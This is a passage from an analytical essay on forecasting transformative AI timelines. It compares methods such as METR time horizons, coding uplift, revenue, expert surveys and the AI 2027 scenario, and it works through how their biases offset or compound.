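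The figures for OpenAI and Google come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Both companies have published data on how AI performs on their internal work. Naam compared these data with the same models' horizons at 80% success, which he estimated from an index of general capability because METR had not measured them. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI of early September 2026, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central figure, so that figure must have been about 12 minutes.

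Part of this gap may come from requests that no AI could complete, a possibility Naam lists among the objections to his argument. Suppose 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague to complete. An AI would then have to complete 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, this alone would make the horizon look ten times shorter. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions, so its horizons don't have this problem.

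Whether the gap is growing matters more, because a growing gap would delay the date by more than the table shows. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. They had rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Neither result is conclusive, because Naam's comparison covers four months and relies on converted figures, and even the messiest of METR's tasks were scored automatically.

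The starting point can be badly wrong without moving the date much. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to that of people. The figure in the title is for Claude Opus 4.5 and uses METR's human times. If better-paid people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon falls to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date for human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026. Near that date the success curves for AI and people almost coincide, so a tiny change in either one greatly changes the task length at which they cross.

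### Whether the growth is exponential

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues' straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons (R² = 0.98). This is weaker evidence for a constant doubling time than it sounds, because the lower part of an S-shaped curve is also nearly exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses METR's data to propose such a curve instead. METR replies on its website that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that without one, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

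The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's results and finds that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. AI went through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may have come from the tasks rather than from faster AI progress. This doesn't explain the fast growth since then, when AI was going through the harder range.

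Growth could also become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues point out that a general AI could in principle complete tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AI is heading there, the doubling time must shorten at some point. A forecaster who keeps the doubling time constant and sets the threshold at tasks that take many years will then predict too late a date. In the data up to March 2025, however, an exponential curve fitted clearly better than one that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

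### When the forecast score is right

The survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed is a good test of how well people can predict benchmarks one year ahead. The full results were:

| Benchmark | Score when forecasts began | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
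| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | not updated | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | not updated | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability, which would have been a reason to expect low published scores even from capable AI.

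Some respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing quickly until the benchmark was nearly saturated. The best model reached only 80.9%, although the models Epoch AI had tested had between them solved 87% of the problems.

A forecast can be right about one score and wrong about the rest of the curve. AI scored 40.7% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, almost exactly as forecast. An S-shaped curve fitted at that point, starting from o3's 24% a year earlier, would have reached 94% around the start of 2030. Starting from the 2% record before o3, it would have reached 94% in November 2026. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026. The choice of starting point therefore changed the date by about three years, and the correct forecast for 2025 could not show which starting point was right.

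RE-Bench illustrates the problem with thresholds. A score of 1 means that the AI matches human experts on a set of machine-learning research problems. AI passed that score in 2025, much as the median respondent expected, though the final score covers five of the seven problems. A forecaster who had used this score as the threshold for automating AI research would have predicted the score correctly but dated the automation too early. Epoch AI points out that the problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments at once.

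Thresholds can also be too demanding. The same respondents who forecast the benchmarks well expected about half the revenue AI companies actually earned. Customers evidently found AI worth paying for before it could do what those forecasters thought necessary.

This is also why two people can agree about every benchmark and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how close AI with a given score is to doing people's jobs, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly without having to change their dates.

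## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from coding speed and revenue

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Because it measures real work directly, its practical meaning is less open to dispute than that of a benchmark score. The AI Futures Project had been using METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging. Less than three months later, new evidence suggested that all three dates were too late.

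### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

All three methods use the AI Futures Model, the project's simulation of AI progress, in which AI speeds up research as AI improves. The model projects effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). The methods differ in how they estimate the amount of effective computation an Automated Coder needs.

To forecast from time horizons, the forecaster must choose the task length an Automated Coder would have to manage. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. The forecast date also depends heavily on whether growth speeds up. In April, Kokotajlo's inputs were an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, and a doubling time of four months. Starting from the 3.1 hours that METR published in May 2026, the horizon would need 9.3 more doublings, which would take 37 months and end in June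 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is June 2028.

To forecast from revenue, the forecaster guesses how much the leading AI company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, then estimates when revenue will reach that level. The project measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain. At the current pace of 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so they assumed five- to sevenfold growth a year. If the Automated Coder arrives when revenue is ten times today's, that will take 12 months at the old rate and 14 to 17 months at the slower ones. If it arrives when revenue is a hundred times today's, those times double.

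Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it can bias the forecast in either direction. A company can earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers, or by widening its margins, without its AI getting any better, which would make the forecast too early. If a company keeps its best models for its own researchers, revenue understates what its AI can do, and the forecast is too late.

The forecasters gave the most weight to coding uplift, partly because they were less unsure what value an Automated Coder would correspond to.

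### The simple uplift model

An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus one. The simple version of the method assumes that this contribution keeps doubling at a constant rate. If uplift is u today, u − 1 doubles every T months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

T × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)] months

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an endpoint of 20x. The contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

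The endpoint has little effect on the date. The full model puts it at 32x in the median case, which adds only three and a half months. Accelerating growth also affects the date less here than with time horizons, because fewer doublings are left. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves by three months, compared with a year for time horizons.

Today's uplift and the doubling time matter much more:

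| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 1.04x | March 2029 | April 2030 | October 2031 |

### Staff surveys and METR's experiment

The 4x in the first row is the geometric mean of answers to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Lifland and colleagues thought that employees probably overestimate their uplift. Employees have to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and thought it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

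The two lowest figures come from an experiment. METR (2026) asked 57 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Ten of them had taken part in a 2025 study, in which AI made tasks take 19% longer. This time, AI reduced task time by 18% for those ten, an uplift of about 1.2x, and by 4% for the 47 new developers, an uplift of about 1.04x. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

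METR thought these figures were probably too low because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to do half their work without it, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

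A few missing tasks can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens eight of them by half an hour each and reduces the other two to an hour each. The developer's true uplift is 100/78, or 1.28x. If the developer doesn't submit those two tasks, the measured uplift is 80/76, or 1.05x.

With a doubling time of five months, the staff's figure gives September 2027 and METR's figures give May 2029 and April 2030. If the biases run as expected, the staff's date is too early and METR's dates are too late, so the true date should lie between them. But the figures also come from different groups of people. Anthropic's engineers can use models that nobody outside the company has, and METR's data collection began in August 2025. If METR's results describe uplift at the end of 2025, they give dates of about September 2028 and September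 2029 instead.

The range also covers only the uncertainty about today's uplift, because both ends use the same doubling time and endpoint. An error in the doubling time therefore biases both ends in the same direction. If u − 1 instead doubles every three and a half months, the range moves earlier, to between May 2027 and March 2029.

The evidence for the doubling time also came from the staff surveys. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so u − 1 had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

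Exaggeration by staff doesn't necessarily distort this rate. If they always report three times AI's real contribution, they overstate its level but not its growth rate. But if the first survey was accurate and the true uplift in the second was only 2x, the doubling time was three and a half months, even before any correction for Mythos Preview.

### Agreement in August

Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck by how the three methods had "independently" given basically the same answer. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he thought the agreement was some reason to be more confident. His final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027.

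Lifland and Halstead used the same three methods with their own inputs and reached much later dates. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance of October 2070 or later. The dates Kokotajlo got from the three methods were therefore closer together than the three forecasters' dates were. When one person chooses all the inputs, their general optimism or caution about AI can affect every method in the same way. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift figures.

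All three methods also used the model's projection of effective computation. If that projection is too slow, they all give too late a date for an Automated Coder, however the forecaster sets the requirement. It may be too slow for two reasons. Halstead noted that some of the model's inputs had not changed since December, though he had since come to expect more spending on AI. He also mentioned a rumoured advance in the first stage of training that might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

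The final dates included some allowance for errors in the other direction. Lifland moved his later because the model might have unknown flaws and useful training data might run short. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

All of the project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who reads them as unconditional forecasts will get too early a date if governments or companies deliberately slow development.

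The AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions all moved its forecasts earlier. In April, it moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, it moved both medians slightly earlier again.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

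METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central measurement of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

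The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, gives the same figure. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with others in April 2025, AI-driven acceleration reaches that level five months later.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this estimate with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which gave the earliest dates, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In the update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one in 2027, provided nobody slowed AI development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar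 work would arrive before 2028.

A company should have an Automated Coder before it has a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is the harder milestone. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, he thought even the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive at least two years before that date.

### Whether the three methods shared a late bias

Kokotajlo's forecast was a weighted average of the three methods. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight, so it had at least a third. If METR's estimate is about right, and the combined forecast gave less than a 4% chance of what happened, uplift alone can't have given more than about 12%. For a method with a quarter of the weight, the limit would be 16%.

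The inputs to the uplift method also look too cautious in hindsight. Uplift that was 2x in August and doubled every five months would have been about 2.5x in early November. Cotra estimates, with what she calls great uncertainty, that researchers at Anthropic must have been working about ten times as fast. She starts from her estimate of how much algorithmic progress has sped up, which she widens to two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Each further advance is also harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes more work, which brings her estimate to about ten.

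Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x in November. A doubling time of three and a half months from April's 4x would give the same figure. Staff reports may still be too high, and these covered more than coding. But judging by the November figure, the forecasters discounted both the level and the growth rate in the April survey too heavily. If 10x is right for November and applies to coding, the simple model reaches 20x in April 2027 even with a doubling time of five months.

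Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure as explanations for the error, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They inferred that recent one-point gains on the ECI had sped up research more than earlier ones. A model that missed this would forecast too late, whichever method set its requirement for an Automated Coder. The simulations that matched METR's estimate also usually had AI with better research taste, meaning better judgement about which experiments are worth running. In the median one of these simulations, AI's research taste had already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026.

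Halstead said in August that the project was not using research taste to forecast timelines, although early test results suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was as good at it as human experts. None of the three methods measured research taste directly.

Another likely cause is that outsiders get information late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The AI Futures Project published its forecasts a month after that date. Even with different formulas, its forecasts could still have been late, because the public data didn't yet show how fast Anthropic was moving.

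So far, though, the late bias has appeared only in the predicted pace of research. Nobody yet knows whether the November 2027 forecast for the Automated Coder was too late. Research could move faster than expected without the milestone arriving sooner if the last few coding tasks are unusually hard to automate. Halstead thought poor judgement or misaligned goals might hold AI back more than a lack of technical skill.

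### The new dates and the redacted evidence

The November update used several methods to date a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
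| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain runaway progress | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they depend heavily on a few measurements from one company, Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if Anthropic is unusual, several of the forecast dates are too early for the same reason.

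The last method has an additional bias toward early dates because it keeps only simulations that reached a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations did, and these were often growing unusually fast, which makes fast growth look typical. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, growth was slower and the dates moved later.

Readers also can't check more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are still unsure how to put it together. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, which are essential to the figure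 of 1.7.

The measurement that METR did publish is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

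If the 1.4 figure is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) So an informed forecaster could find METR's result either astonishing or close to what they expected, depending on which models the comparison includes.

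The commentator Mowshowitz also explains why outsiders might have missed an acceleration. The public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times to 1.9. METR's investigators had not expected to find much acceleration, so their finding is unlikely to reflect what they already believed.

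Anthropic's interests are less clear. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that when the report came out, the company was planning to go public later in November. Evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. If companies slow down, the project's dates will be too early as predictions of what happens, even if the dates were right about what was technically possible.

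Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them were only catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier, since AI companies had been describing this acceleration publicly.

That seems a fair reading of the project's revision. On its own, a mostly redacted report with an interval this wide would be a weak reason to move a median by years, but it is a better reason when staff surveys, coding agents and revenue already supported a change in the same direction.

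### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, the same forecasters had expected progress to come sooner than it did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. It expressed each result as a percentage of the predicted pace, and overall progress ran at about 65%.

| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | Result |
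|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming benchmark) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The scenario was therefore slightly too late on revenue and too early on the other two measures. The result for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the project's original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the project published, which contained an error.

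AI was also speeding up research much less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the scenario's starting estimate was too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate for early 2025 so much that their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described full automation of coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computation and hiring to slow, which moved their estimates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

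By August, the project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which put it about two to five months behind after 16 months. Kokotajlo also used this comparison to date the Automated Coder, getting mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%. He remarked on how well the result agreed with his other three methods, but he had helped write the scenario, so this was hardly an independent check.

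The August grading still put AI's contribution to research well behind schedule, but METR's November estimate put it five months ahead. The forecasters had lowered their estimates of how much AI was speeding up research because their earlier forecasts were too early. Within a year, those lower estimates appear to have made their forecasts too late.

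## Combining the methods and finding which biases offset each other

The table compares the direction in which each method should err with the direction in which it has erred so far. Confidence refers to the direction of the bias, not its size.

| Method | Target event | Expected bias | Observed on resolved milestones | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation required, 2020 version | A developer can afford to train a transformative model | Disputed, leaning late | Late on growth rates | High |
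| Computation required, corrected version | The same event | Unclear | Too few results | Low |
| Surveys of AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Early from career choice, late from straight-line thinking | Late on intellectual tasks | High for those tasks, low for the target event |
| Company leaders | AGI, loosely defined | Early | Slightly early | Medium |
| Superforecasters and expert panels | AGI, as most panelists would judge it | Late | Late on benchmarks | High for benchmarks, low for AGI |
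| Metaculus | An AI system that passes four tests | Early | Early on two forecasts for an easier target | Low |
| Real-money markets | A company announces AGI | Depends on the price | Almost none resolved | Low |
| Interest rates | Faster economic growth, or extinction | Late in 2022, unclear now | None resolved | Very low |
| Time horizons | AI completes tasks of a chosen length | Late on the trend, early on the threshold | Late on the trend | High for the trend, medium for the threshold |
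| Coding uplift and revenue | Automated Coder | Early with staff reports, late with METR's experiment | Late on the pace of research in 2026 | Medium |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Automated coding, then superintelligence | Early | Early on most measures, late on revenue | Medium |

Confidence is high only for things much narrower than transformative AI, such as benchmark scores and growth rates.

### Biases that offset each other

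Company leaders have usually been slightly early about capabilities, while superforecasters and expert panels have been late. These are the clearest opposite biases in the table, but the groups' dates for AGI are too far apart to confirm each other. Instead, they give a 23-year range, from the leaders' earliest date of 2027 to the panel experts' median of 2050.

The size of past errors suggests that the early part of that range is more likely. Events took at most about three times as long as company leaders forecast, while researchers forecast a wait for a famous mathematical proof that was more than 14 times as long as the actual one. But this comparison is biased towards early dates, because many forecasts that may prove too early have not come due yet.

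The AI Futures Project's work on coding uplift includes two estimates with likely opposite biases, much like the two control groups that Lawlor and colleagues describe. Anthropic's staff probably overstate how much AI helps them, while METR's experiment probably understates it. But combining these estimates offsets errors in only one input, today's uplift.

Time-horizon forecasts contain two errors that partly offset each other. Forecasters have projected the trend too slowly, which makes their dates too late. They have also probably set their thresholds too low, since AI does worse on real work than on METR's tasks, and this makes their dates too early. The errors are roughly the same size: almost eight months for the trend in one example, and 10 to 18 months for a threshold that ignores engineers' knowledge of their own code. A forecaster who made both errors could be about right, and correcting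 only the trend would make the forecast less accurate.

### Groups that err in the same direction

Researchers, superforecasters and the 2020 computation model form the main late-biased group. Researchers' and superforecasters' forecasts have matched to the year twice, first on 2060 and later on 2047, though the two groups defined the event differently each time. Since they agreed equally closely on two dates 13 years apart, their agreement gives little reassurance that either date is right.

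Another group of forecasts now falls around 2027 to 2031. It includes the corrected computation model, the Metaculus median for general AI, the company leaders' dates and the AI Futures Project's dates for its own milestones. These forecasts don't obviously err in the same direction, but they share evidence, much of it from benchmarks. They also all rely on continued scaling, so a plateau would make them all too early, and combining them couldn't offset that error.

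Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. They add that the firms that spend the most on AI often publish the earliest dates, so their spending and their forecasts reinforce each other and don't count as separate evidence. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears falling behind, whatever date it privately expects.

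A forecast sometimes depends more on the forecaster than on the method. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different dates. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts fit this pattern, since Kokotajlo's forecasts varied less across his three methods than they differed from his colleagues' forecasts. Three methods used by one person should therefore count for less than three methods used by people who disagree.

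### Two methods that agree on 2032

A small calculation shows how much the direction of bias matters. Suppose the true date is 2028, 2032 or 2036, each equally likely before any forecast is made, and two methods with independent errors both give 2032. A late-biased method gives a date four years too late with probability 0.50, the correct date with probability 0.45, and a date four years too early with probability 0.05. For an early-biased method, the probabilities of the early and late errors are swapped.

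Start with one method of each kind. If the true date is 2032, both are exactly right, which has probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. If the true date is 2028, both are four years late. That is common for the late-biased method but rare for the early-biased one, so the probability is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. The probability for 2036 is also 0.025, because the same thing happens in reverse. The chance that the true date is 2032 is therefore

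0.2025 / (0.025 + 0.2025 + 0.025) ≈ 80%

If both methods are late-biased, the chance that both are four years late is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The likeliest date is then 2028, with a probability of

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2025 + 0.0025) ≈ 55%

| What says 2032 | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late-biased method | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Two late-biased methods | 55% | 45% | 1% |
| Opposite biases | 10% | 80% | 10% |
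| Opposite biases, with a 30% chance that the "early-biased" method is really late-biased | 30% | 65% | 6% |
| Opposite biases, with a 20% chance that the early-biased forecaster copied the late-biased one | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Opposite but weaker biases | 34% | 31% | 34% |

Adding a second late-biased method makes 2036 less likely but does not raise the probability of 2032. Adding an early-biased method raises the probability of 2032 from 45% to 80%.

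That gain depends on knowing the direction of each method's bias. If there is a 30% chance that the method assumed to be biased early is actually biased late, the probability of 2032 falls from 80% to 65%. Agreement on 2032 raises the chance that both methods are biased late from 30% to 44%, because two late-biased methods will both give 2032 more often than two methods with opposite biases will.

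The last row of the table uses weaker biases. Each method errs by four years in its usual direction with probability 0.5, is right with probability 0.3, and errs by four years in the other direction with probability 0.2. When the methods agree on 2032, its probability is 31%, slightly below the one in three it started with. In this model, agreement raises a date's probability only if the square of the chance of being right is larger than the product of the chances of the two errors. The stronger biases meet this condition (0.45² is 0.2025 and the product is 0.025), but the weaker ones don't (0.3² is 0.09 and the product is 0.10).

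Combining methods with opposite biases helps when each method rarely errs in the direction opposite to its bias, but AI forecasts don't look that consistent. Metaculus would be expected to err early, yet its 2020 median for weakly general AI will be more than 22 years too late if its current median is right. The AI Futures Project was too early in 2025 and apparently too late in August 2026. The 80% is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a typical result.

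Multiplying the probabilities is also correct only if the methods use separate evidence. A more cautious approach is to average the forecasts' probability distributions. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than averaging the views of three forecasters who disagree. In the example, each method alone gives 2032 a probability of 45%, so the average is also 45%. Averaging ignores any real corroboration between the methods, but it is safer when the forecasters have all read the same things.

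Ord argues more broadly that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone with a wide distribution. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He also uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show how much information a single number can leave out. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then, and his median was 2030. Someone who compares one forecaster's most likely year with another's median can find a gap even if the two forecasters agree completely.

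Todd points out that the scenario in *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely path, which was faster than their median. This accounts for some of its early bias. The size of its error also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, but the median across individual predictions was 84%.

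### Whether similar shifts strengthen the signal

Sarma and colleagues argue from shifts in forecasts rather than from agreement on a date. Surveys, Metaculus and the computation models, which Sarma and colleagues treat as independent methods, all moved earlier. They rate this shared shift as highly robust and any specific date as having low robustness. They explain that these ratings concern consistency and independence, not accuracy about particular dates.

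The claim holds for a limited conclusion, that AI has improved faster than people expected in 2020. Similarly, if three thermometers all read several degrees too low and all three rise, the room is almost certainly getting warmer, but its temperature is still uncertain. The forecasts' shared shift adds little evidence of AI's faster progress, because benchmarks and measurements of computation already show it directly. The shift adds even less about how far AI still has to go, which is what forecasters disagree about most.

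The shifts are also only partly independent. The survey median fell after ChatGPT came out, and Metaculus forecasts often move after a major model release, so both partly reflect people's reactions to the same products. The computation models moved for a better reason, because measured growth rates replaced Cotra's assumptions, and that correction holds regardless of how people reacted to chatbots.

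Sarma and colleagues also mention a European policy assessment, which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They call the assessment independent, but they also say that it reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it too. A second review of the same evidence may catch mistakes in the first, but it doesn't count as a second approach by Lawlor and colleagues' standard.

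The sizes of the shifts don't match either. Between the two surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the forecast for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier.

Forecasts that converge from opposite sides are more convincing than forecasts that all shift in one direction, because general enthusiasm about AI can't explain the convergence. Some forecasts have converged this way. Ord notes that after 2023 Kokotajlo, who had expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs by about 2027, moved his dates later, while Ege Erdil, who had expected it much later, moved his earlier. But people who read each other's work may converge for that reason alone, and Kokotajlo then began moving his dates earlier, starting with the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update.

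### Karnofsky's case from several angles

In 2021 Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put several ways of forecasting transformative AI into one table and drew an overall conclusion from them:

| Angle | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Davidson's base rates | 8% | 13% | 20% |
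| Karnofsky's conclusion | More than 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

He also cited a projection based on the history of the world economy, which implied growth of more than 30% a year beginning between 2043 and 2065. He used Davidson's base rates mainly to ask whether transformative AI this century would be too surprising to believe, so their much lower probabilities don't really contradict the other estimates.

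The survey and the biological anchors had medians only five years apart, but both methods are biased late. As with the two late-biased methods that gave 2032, their agreement was stronger evidence against a date much later than 2060 than for a date close to 2060. None of the methods in the table has a known early bias. The economic projection is the most independent of them because it needs no data about AI, but nobody yet knows which way it errs.

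The close match in Karnofsky's table was also slightly suspicious. Ord reproduces a 2023 Epoch AI summary in which every leading estimate had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. If two methods had independent, normally distributed errors of that size, their medians would fall within five years of each other only about one time in seven. Either luck or shared assumptions could explain the match.

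Karnofsky acknowledged the lack of independence. Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, had produced many of the reports, though outside experts had reviewed most of the important ones. He imagined a sceptic who found the discussion too "small, homogeneous and insular" to act on until hundreds or thousands of experts had examined it. He agreed with that description, but thought that waiting for a mature field could take too long and that making the argument better known was the best way to attract people who could refute it.

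That is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but it doesn't make the methods any more independent. The group's insularity also did harm, and on the evidence so far it probably made the dates too late. The sceptic had feared that a small group had talked itself into believing it lived at an extraordinary moment, which would normally make dates too early.

### Directions chosen in hindsight

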